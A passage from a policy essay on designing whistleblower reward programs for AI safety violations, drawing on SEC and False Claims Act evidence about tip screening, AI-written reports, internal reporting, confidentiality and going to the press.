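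The government has pursued about 22 percent of these suits in recent years. That is a much higher success rate than for SEC tips, although the two figures measure different things. One likely reason is that a lawsuit costs more to prepare than a tip, which discourages people with weak claims.

A whistleblower's suit may be accurate even if the government declines to join it. According to TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, whistleblowers who continued without the government obtained $2.29 billion in settlements and judgments that year. But the total appears to include a $1.6 billion judgment against the drug company Janssen. TAF Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026) notes that this judgment is on appeal and has not yet brought in any money. Without it, the total would be about $700 million.

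### Tips written with AI

AI tools make it easier to write a convincing report. Bantz (2026), in *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave*, quotes a defense lawyer who says that allegations that once filled a paragraph now run to 10 or 20 pages with citations. A former federal prosecutor told him that the government's fraud lawyers were "being deluged". Paul Perkins, who helped oversee the Justice Department's revised policy on False Claims Act suits, also attributes part of their growth to AI, according to Insurance Journal. Most of these people now defend companies, so they have an interest in describing the suits as a nuisance. The Justice Department welcomes data miners who use AI well, and asks them to consider innocent explanations for a pattern before they sue.

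Officials can misread AI's output too. One lawyer Bantz interviewed had clients who received government subpoenas based on AI analysis that lacked the proper context. In one case the government, not a data miner, had made the mistake. The investigation appears to have ended once the company explained the data, but the company still had to respond to the subpoena.

In their 2024 essay *AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program*, published in Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders warn that AI could increase the number of tips faster than it helps staff process them. Frivolous tips cost nothing to send but cost the SEC a good deal to process. A company could use AI to search for violations by its competitors and report them in bulk. It could also flood the agency with minor tips, even about itself, to distract attention from something worse. The essay gives no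 example of a company doing either, though it reports that ransomware gangs have threatened to tip off the SEC about companies they had hacked.

An AI safety program would face the same tactics, because developers publish long documents that anyone can feed to an AI model. A rival could ask a model to compare a developer's safety framework with its release notes and list every apparent gap. Restricting rewards to insiders would remove the financial reason for most such tips. About 38 percent of the people the SEC rewarded in 2024 were outsiders, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), so the SEC would lose a lot by adopting that rule, but an AI program would lose much less.

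The False Claims Act screens reports less strictly. A court can dismiss a suit if its allegations are already public, unless the whistleblower has independent knowledge that adds something important. *Artificial Intelligence, the False Claims Act, and the Public Disclosure Bar* (2023), by the law firm Wiley, suggests that someone who built a case with an AI tool may struggle to show such knowledge. But this rule covers only information disclosed through certain channels, such as the news media and government reports. An AI reward law that copied it should add the developer's own publications.

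Neither rule stops an insider from using AI. An engineer could turn one ambiguous message into 20 persuasive pages, and a dishonest employee could forge a chain of messages in minutes. Reviewers should give no weight to length or polish and check any document against the company's own copy.

### A screening example

Suppose a program receives 1,000 tips, of which 50 are accurate. If reviewers accept 80 percent of the accurate tips and 5 percent of the others, the program will investigate 40 accurate tips and about 48 inaccurate ones. Even with fairly good screening, more than half of the investigations would be unfounded, because inaccurate tips outnumber accurate ones by 19 to 1.

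| Change to the example | Tips reviewed | Accurate tips accepted | Inaccurate tips accepted | Accurate share of accepted tips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 40 | 48 | 46 percent |
| Twice as many inaccurate tips | 1,950 | 40 | 95 | 30 percent |
| Stricter reviewers, who accept 60 percent of accurate tips and 1 percent of others | 1,000 | 30 | 10 | 76 percent |
| A filing rule that keeps out 80 percent of inaccurate tips and 10 percent of accurate ones | 235 | 36 | 10 | 79 percent |
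| A second, equally accurate review of every accepted tip | 1,000, then 88 | 32 | 2 | 93 percent |

The filing rule does slightly better than stricter reviewers and saves most of the review work. If each tip took ten hours to review, 1,000 tips would take five to six people a year, while 235 tips would take little more than one person. The second review is best at screening out inaccurate tips, but it loses 18 of the 50 accurate ones, one of which might concern the most dangerous model. It also works this well only if the second reviewer does not repeat the first one's errors, which is unlikely when both are guessing about the same uncertain risk.

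Unfounded investigations would also be concentrated on very few companies. If ten developers were subject to the law, 48 such investigations would average nearly five each. Developers could then argue, with some justification, that the program amounted to harassment, and regulators might start to disregard reports about them.

### Records and judgments

The claim that the company skipped the test is much easier to check than most claims about AI risk. A three-week test normally leaves a plan, staff schedules, computer logs and results. If the engineer is wrong, the company can show this by producing results dated before the launch. To refute a true report, it would have to forge those records and persuade the people who should have run the test to lie.

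Records cannot settle a claim that the model is too dangerous to release. The next table uses invented error rates to show how much this matters. It assumes a $10 million fine, a $2 million reward and a report in every case, and ignores retaliation.

| | "The company never ran the test" | "The safeguards are too weak" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that officials accept an accurate report | 95 percent | 60 percent |
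| Chance that officials accept an inaccurate report | 1 percent | 20 percent |
| Company's incentive to comply | $9.4 million | $4 million |
| Smallest penalty that makes lying unprofitable | About $20,000 | $500,000 |

When officials have to judge the danger, the same fine gives the company less than half the incentive, and the penalty for lying has to be about 25 times larger. That penalty would also be nearly useless in practice, because prosecutors could rarely prove that someone did not believe the opinion they gave about a risk.

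Reviewers can check a judgment more easily if they separate it from the facts behind it. For example, "the model is dangerous" is an opinion, but records can confirm that "the model guided untrained volunteers through eight of the ten steps in our trial, and managers approved the release a week later." The reporting form could ask insiders to list separately what they saw, what they inferred and what they think of the risk. Penalties for lying would then apply to what they said they saw and any documents they attached. An insider whose opinion the regulator rejected would lose the reward but keep the protection against retaliation.

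Even a report that a company skipped a safety test may depend partly on judgment. If the company ran a four-day test instead of the planned three weeks, its records would show how long the test lasted but not whether it was good enough. Officials would have less to decide if the company's safety framework stated the length and method of each test.

### Safeguards and their costs

| Safeguard | What it mainly keeps out | Main cost |
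|---|---|---|
| Documents, or directions to them | Vague and speculative tips | Excludes people who saw something but cannot identify a record |
| Sworn statement | Careless tips | May frighten insiders who are unsure |
| Criminal penalties for lying | False reports | A small risk of convicting an honest person |
| Bars on repeat filers | Bulk filers | May exclude a later accurate report |
| Expert reviewers | Mistaken reports and weak claims of danger | High salaries and conflicts of interest |
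| Payment only after confirmation | Profits from lies and errors | Delay and uncertainty for honest insiders |

Requiring documents would be the most effective of these against AI-written tips, but a strict requirement would exclude an engineer who heard about the cancellation in a meeting. It would also push people to copy confidential files. Asking for specific leads is a better rule. The Justice Department describes the best whistleblower suits as giving it a roadmap of facts to check, witnesses to interview and evidence to obtain. An engineer who can name the test, the date of the meeting and the people present has given a regulator enough to start investigating. The department also reserves the right to seek dismissal of benefits-fraud suits that are not specific enough, and an AI office could likewise close a vague tip quickly and invite the sender to resubmit it with more detail.

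Sworn statements and criminal penalties cost the government little, but honest people worry about them too. Fear of legal consequences discouraged some of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample. The program should state clearly that a sincere mistake is not a crime, and offer the advice that Beri and Baker recommend for insiders who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause. Such advice could also prevent mistaken reports. An adviser might have told the engineer to check first whether anyone else had run the test. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers in the sample knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, but the sample includes only successful reports, so we can't tell from it how often insiders are wrong.

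The SEC can permanently bar a person who makes three or more frivolous claims for awards. It barred one person in 2024 and five in 2025. This rule does not stop people who send thousands of poor tips but never claim an award. An AI program could limit how many tips it reviews from one person each year, with an exception for an imminent release. Anonymous filers could evade the limit by using several names, unless each had to file through a lawyer who knew their identity. The program could also require a small deposit and return it whenever a tip is specific enough to check. The deposit would be a minor expense for an engineer but a large one for someone sending 6,000 tips a year.

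Expert reviewers are the only safeguard that improves accuracy on judgments about danger. In Buccirossi and colleagues' model, greater accuracy always helps. At the median pay of an Anthropic engineer, about $557,000, a review budget of $5 million would hire about nine reviewers. A government would probably pay less and attract fewer candidates. The best candidates will often have worked for the companies they would judge, or hope to. In 2016 a Deutsche Bank whistleblower turned down a large SEC award to protest the movement of senior bank officials to the SEC and what he saw as the agency's failure to act against the bank. An AI office should bar reviewers from handling reports about former employers and make them wait before joining a developer, though both rules would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

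A program protects its money best by paying only after a tip is confirmed. If the program in the screening example paid $500,000 as soon as reviewers accepted a tip, it would pay $24 million for the 48 inaccurate tips and $20 million for the 40 accurate ones. The first stage of a staged reward should therefore be paid when the regulator confirms the reported fact, rather than when it opens an investigation. Confirming the skipped test might take a few days, because the regulator only has to ask for the results.

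Confirming a tip can also become slow. SEC staff lawyers gather sworn statements from the investigators who used the tip, then draft a recommendation. Two other legal offices review it before a panel issues a preliminary decision. The claimant can contest that decision, and the commissioners then have 30 days to call for a further review. In fiscal 2024 the SEC's whistleblower office had 18 attorneys besides its managers and received 396 award applications, and the commission issued 163 final orders. An AI program with fixed rewards and perhaps a dozen awards a year could skip most of these steps, since it would mainly need to decide whether the reported fact was true and whether the insider was the first to report it.

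## Effects on motives, internal reporting and secrecy

Even a program that paid only for accurate reports could cause harm. Critics fear that rewards would replace conscience as the motive for reporting, tempt insiders to report externally instead of to their own company, make safety teams guarded, and put secrets at risk. Researchers have run experiments on rewards and motives, and the SEC has published some figures on internal reporting. The fears about safety teams and secrets rest mostly on reasoning.

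### Money and conscience

An engineer who would report the skipped test because it seems right may find reporting distasteful once it pays $2 million, or may worry that colleagues will think money was the reason. Economists call this crowding out. It could matter a lot for AI, because almost all the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had a moral motive.

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, tested rewards for whistleblowing with 471 students at a Californian university. Some formed firms of one manager and two employees, and others played the public. A manager could break the law to double the firm's shared fund, which benefited the employees but cost each member of the public $1. Each employee decided in advance whether to report a manager who did this. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In some sessions the employee also received a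 $5 reward, for a net gain of $2.50. The experiment also varied whether the public knew that the lawbreaking cost them money, and whether they could send whistleblowers a smiling or frowning face.

| The public | Employees who would report without a reward | Employees who would report for a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know about its losses and cannot respond | 19 percent | 59 percent |
| Does not know about its losses but can respond | 9 percent | 40 percent |
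| Knows about its losses but cannot respond | 23 percent | 21 percent |
| Knows about its losses and can respond | 18 percent | 57 percent |

Overall, about 17 percent of employees would report without a reward and 46 percent with one. The public did not turn against paid whistleblowers. A few people sent frowning faces to unpaid whistleblowers, but nobody sent one to a paid whistleblower.

Rewards made no difference when the public knew about its losses but could not respond. Butler and colleagues speculated that employees may have felt a stronger moral duty when the public knew about the harm, and that the payment may have weakened it. Each of the eight groups had only 20 to 34 employees, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

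Evidence from real companies also suggests that rewards work. Butler and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, which found that employees uncovered 41 percent of corporate frauds in industries where they could earn a reward under the False Claims Act, compared with 14 percent elsewhere. But those industries may differ in other ways.

Fiorin (2021), in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, found that rewards reduced reporting when the reports could lead to punishment. He asked 2,040 employees of Afghan schools to report confidentially, by phone, which colleagues had been absent from work. Among those told that the education ministry might punish absent colleagues, a reward lowered the share who reported someone from 15.2 to 10.4 percent. Among those guaranteed that the ministry would never see their answers, a reward raised that share from 6.4 to 12.1 percent.

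Fiorin concludes that people dislike taking money to harm a colleague. In later interviews, 42 percent of school staff said unpaid reporting was wrong, and 69 percent said paid reporting was wrong. Rewards reduced reporting only in schools where most staff opposed paid reporting, and they did not make the reports less accurate.

Neither experiment closely resembles the situation at a frontier developer. The case of the engineer who reports the skipped test is more like the American experiment, because the engineer accuses managers and the company pays the fine. But the evaluators who stopped work could also lose their jobs after an investigation, and they may be the engineer's friends. A program that fines the company and spares staff who followed instructions should meet less of the reluctance that Fiorin found.

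AI researchers also have much more at stake than the students, who risked $2.50. An engineer might risk $2 million in equity, and much of any reward would replace that loss. Many researchers have strong views on AI risk. Kokotajlo and Coxon left their companies with no prospect of a reward, and people with similar convictions might report regardless of what the government offered. A reward would matter more to a colleague who is troubled by the canceled test but has a mortgage and doubts that reporting is worth the risk.

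Suppose 100 engineers each know of a different violation, and 30 of them would report it without a reward. Fiorin found that a reward cut reporting by about a third when punishment was possible. If a reward deterred a third of the 30 engineers, it would have to persuade 10 of the other 70, or one in seven, to make up the loss. The reward in the American experiment persuaded well over that share. There is no good evidence on whether AI staff would respond more like the people in Fiorin's study or those in the American one.

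A program can limit the damage by making the money optional. The SEC pays only people who apply, so an engineer who dislikes the idea of payment can report without claiming a reward, or claim it and give it away. Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that "prosocial" rewards, from which the whistleblower does not personally profit, motivated people no less than cash did. A company's lawyers could still suggest that the engineer acted for money, but the engineer would have a better answer after declining the reward or giving it away.

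Governments can also tell people to report. In a laboratory experiment, Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, found that rewards, fines for insiders who stayed silent, and simple commands all increased reporting. A reward law could therefore state that staff should report a skipped safety test, so that the payment looks like support for a duty rather than the reason for it.

### Telling the company first

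Critics worry that a large reward would send staff straight to the government. A manager who learns about a canceled safety test in time can reinstate it the same afternoon, while a regulator might need weeks. In *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014), Britain's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, warned that rewards could undermine companies' own reporting systems.

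The best evidence against the concern that rewards discourage internal reporting is in the SEC's *OWB 2021 Annual Report*. The agency rewarded 108 people that year, and about 60 percent of them were current or former insiders. More than three-quarters of these insiders had raised the problem internally before going to the SEC, or knew that a supervisor or compliance officer was already aware of it.

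The figure is less reassuring than it looks. It covers only insiders whose tips succeeded, leaving out the 40 percent of recipients who were outsiders, and it counts people who said nothing because they thought their managers already knew. Cleary Gottlieb's *Record Breaking Year for Whistleblowers Suggests Disconnect in Internal Reporting* calculates that about 16 of roughly 65 insiders went to the SEC without raising the problem internally, and that the share who did raise it had fallen from more than 80 percent. Nobody knows how many of the 16 would have told their company without a reward.

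The SEC has since stopped publishing the figure. After including it every year since 2014, the agency dropped it from its 2022 report without explanation (Platt 2023, *Going Dark(er)*). It is also missing from the 2025 report.

The SEC (2011) does not require insiders to tell their company first, but its rules favor those who do. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*, someone who reports internally and gives the SEC the same information within 120 days is treated as having reported to the SEC on the date of the internal report. For example, an engineer who told the compliance department on June 1 and the SEC on June 20 would rank ahead of a colleague who went straight to the SEC on June 10.

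An insider who reports internally can also get credit for what the company then finds. Suppose California had a reward program with this rule, and an engineer reported one skipped test internally. The developer investigated, found six more and told the state about all seven. If the state then collected the maximum fine of $1 million for each, a 30 percent share would be $2.1 million, instead of $300,000 for the one test the engineer reported. The SEC may also raise a whistleblower's award for using an internal reporting system and lower it for interfering with one. It lowered no awards for interference in fiscal 2025.

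The SEC's rules seem to work in some large cases. In November 2020 the agency awarded more than $28 million to a whistleblower whose internal report had led the company to investigate itself.

If these rules were copied for AI developers, an engineer who persuaded the managers to reinstate the test would receive no reward, because there would be no fine. A program that paid $2 million for getting the test run before launch could make this worse, because the engineer would receive the money for going straight to the regulator but nothing for persuading the managers.

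The program could close this gap by giving the company a short chance to act. The engineer would tell someone with the power to reinstate the test and could then go to the regulator after, say, three days. The $2 million would be available only if the company had refused or done nothing, so an engineer could gain nothing by not warning the company. The law should waive the waiting period if the launch is less than three days away, if everyone with the power to act took part in the decision, or if the engineer has good reason to expect the company to destroy evidence.

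The SEC normally makes compliance staff wait 120 days after telling the company before they can qualify for an award, and the chips bill would do the same. That is much too long when a company cancels a test ten days before launch.

Telling the company also exposes the engineer. If a regulator asks for the test records a week after the engineer complained about them, the managers will know whom to suspect. California's SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, which helps, but it entitles the employee only to monthly updates. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's reporting channels went through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. A reward program should not require internal reporting unless the channel leads to someone independent of the managers who made the decision, such as a board member.

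### Candor inside safety teams

Safety work depends on people writing down doubts before they are sure. An evaluator might tell colleagues in a memo that a model's safeguards may not hold against a determined attacker. If the memo could earn one of those colleagues $2 million, the evaluator might raise the doubt only in conversation, or keep quiet. Managers might also share test results with only a few trusted people, leaving fewer staff able to notice a mistake.

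No study appears to have measured what rewards do to frank discussion in safety teams, so any claim about that effect is conjecture. Butler and colleagues planned to check whether whistleblowing damaged cohesion within the firms they studied, but a report took effect in only 3 of 103 firms, too few to show anything. According to Compliance Week, the British government worried in 2014 that rewards could make people far more suspicious of whistleblowers, and that some employees might become more interested in policing their employer than in working for it. This was a prediction, since Britain had no such program for workers in general.

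The effect may be modest because staff at frontier developers already know that lawsuits and government investigations can expose their memos. SB 53 also already protects some of their colleagues if they report a danger. A reward would add to this existing risk of exposure by giving those colleagues a stronger motive to report.

The effect also depends on what the program pays for. If it rewards reports of danger, a memo raising safety concerns is valuable evidence, and its author has reason to be careful about what they write. If it rewards reports of skipped tests and hidden results, the memo is worth little, because it records an opinion rather than facts about what the company did. A program that covers danger could exclude reports based only on a colleague's opinion or on doubts the company was still investigating. That would protect early discussion without protecting managers who read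 the memo and released the model anyway.

Rewards could even improve discussion, since managers who know that staff may report them have a reason to respond properly to a memo that raises a concern. There is no evidence for this either. The agency could find out by paying for an anonymous survey of safety staff before the program begins and every year after that, asking whether they have avoided putting a concern in writing.

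### Protecting secrets and identities

The evidence in an AI case may itself be dangerous. If the developer had run the biological weapons test, the results might include instructions that would help an attacker. Internal messages can also reveal how the company trains its models or where its security is weak.

A reward program can reduce this risk by paying only for reports to a designated agency whose staff must by law keep them secret. It should also tell insiders what to leave out. The engineer does not need to send the model's weights, which are the numbers that make it work, or the questions that evaluators planned to ask it. Specific leads are enough for the regulator to demand the rest from the company. Under the SEC's rules, an insider who copies files illegally could also lose the reward, because the agency generally gives no credit for information if a US court finds that the person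 committed a crime to get it.

Reports that involve classified work need a separate route. Some developers supply military or intelligence agencies, and an employee who sent classified material to reviewers without security clearance could commit a crime even if the report was accurate. The program could employ a few reviewers with clearance, or the employee could report to the inspector general of the agency that bought the system. The inspector general could then confirm to the reward office that the report was accurate without passing on the details.

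Insiders also want to keep their names secret. Under the SEC's system, a lawyer can file the tip, check who the whistleblower is, and keep the signed form. The agency asks its questions through the lawyer, and the whistleblower doesn't have to give the agency a name until just before collecting an award. This lets an engineer help an investigation for years without the agency knowing who they are.

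Anonymity protects whistleblowers much less when few people know the secret. If 12 people knew about the canceled test and only four had seen the messages, the company could quickly narrow down the suspects. Fiorin makes the same point about schools, where an absent teacher could guess which colleagues had noticed. The regulator could help by asking for the test records of every model the developer had released that year, so that the request did not single out one team.

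Secrecy also makes it harder to protect the insider. The FCA and PRA observed that American agencies could not warn a company to leave a particular employee alone unless the employee gave up confidentiality, because the warning would reveal who had reported it. An AI whistleblower program should let the insider give up confidentiality at any time, for example after noticing signs of retaliation.

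The agency will also have to decide how much to publish about its awards. Platt complains that the SEC does not say which case an award relates to or what percentage it paid, and argues that combined statistics could not identify anyone. That argument is convincing for a program that rewards 100 people a year. But if an AI program covered ten developers and made perhaps a dozen awards, even the type of violation could identify the company and the team. An AI office could publish award figures combined over several years, along with the number of tips it received and how long it took to answer them.

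### Going to the press first

SEC rules disadvantage people who go to a journalist first. In the next table's example, an engineer learns that a developer lied to investors about its safety tests, tells someone on June 1, and files a tip with the SEC on June 20.

| Whom the engineer tells on June 1 | Date from which the SEC credits the engineer | If this leads the SEC to open a case on June 12 |
|---|---|---|
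| The company's compliance department | June 1 | The engineer can earn a reward |
| A state attorney general | June 1 | The engineer can earn a reward |
| A newspaper | June 20 | The engineer can earn a reward only if the later tip contributes significantly |

The SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2025) denied an award to a whistleblower who had given information to a reporter. The reporter passed it to another government agency, and the SEC widened an investigation partly because of news articles and information from that agency. The whistleblower filed a tip with the SEC eight months later. The SEC held that the whistleblower has to give it the information, and that the 120-day rule does not cover reports to journalists. The tip also contained little about the conduct that the SEC eventually punished.

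Whistleblower advocates want the SEC to treat press sources like people who report to Congress or another agency. Doing the same for AI would carry risks, because journalists have no duty to protect a developer's security secrets and a published story may reveal dangerous information that nobody can take back. But press attention led OpenAI to change its exit agreements in 2024. A reward that steers insiders away from journalists could leave the public knowing less if the agency that receives their reports does nothing.

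A Transformer reporter who has worked extensively with whistleblowers says they usually go to the press only after official channels have failed them. EU law can protect someone who goes public if the authorities did not act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. An AI reward program could adopt a similar rule, under which an engineer who reported to the agency first would keep the right to a reward after speaking to a journalist if the agency had taken no action within, say, 90 days. The wait would have to be much shorter if the report concerned a test canceled ten days before launch. The engineer should still leave out any technical details that could help an attacker.

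### Britain and the European Union

Governments that have weighed these risks disagree about rewards. Before rejecting them in 2014, the FCA and PRA visited American agencies, and the FCA sent an employee to work at the SEC. They concluded that rewards helped only a few whistleblowers, required a costly bureaucracy and generated large legal fees. They also found no evidence that rewards had led to more or better reports. They worried that people might entrap others in order to report them, and that courts might distrust witnesses who stood to gain.

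Some of these conclusions have not held up well. The SEC's program was about three years old when the regulators studied it, and it had made only a handful of awards. Butler and colleagues say the regulators were wrong even then to claim there was no evidence. The SEC received about 4,000 tips in 2015 and more than three times as many in 2025, even excluding the two people who send thousands. This increase does not prove that the quality of tips improved.

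Other objections from 2014 apply strongly to AI. The British regulators issued fines in fewer than 1 percent of the whistleblowing cases they handled, because they usually dealt with problems through supervision. A reward funded by fines would therefore have paid almost nobody, and an AI regulator that mostly ordered companies to run missing tests would have the same problem. The regulators also thought the public would resent large payments to well-paid people for doing their duty. An engineer at Anthropic earns far more than most of the taxpayers who might fund the reward.

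In November 2025 Britain's tax authority, HMRC, began offering informants 15 to 30 percent of the extra tax it collects because of their information, in cases worth at least £1.5 million. The change weakens the claim that large rewards do not suit British norms, but it is less relevant to AI safety, where a good tip may bring in no money.

*Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards* argues for extending rewards from financial wrongdoing to environmental offenses, because the harm can be greater than in securities cases and is hard to undo. The same is true of harm from a dangerous AI model, especially if its weights have spread. But even the United States rewards reports of only a few kinds of environmental violation.

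The EU's 2019 whistleblowing directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws but does not pay them. An engineer who reported the skipped test through the AI Office's anonymous channel would receive no reward to offset any lost equity. The protection may also do little for someone whose employer is in San Francisco. If the AI Office published the number and quality of the reports it received, people designing reward programs would have their first evidence of how many AI insiders come forward without payment.
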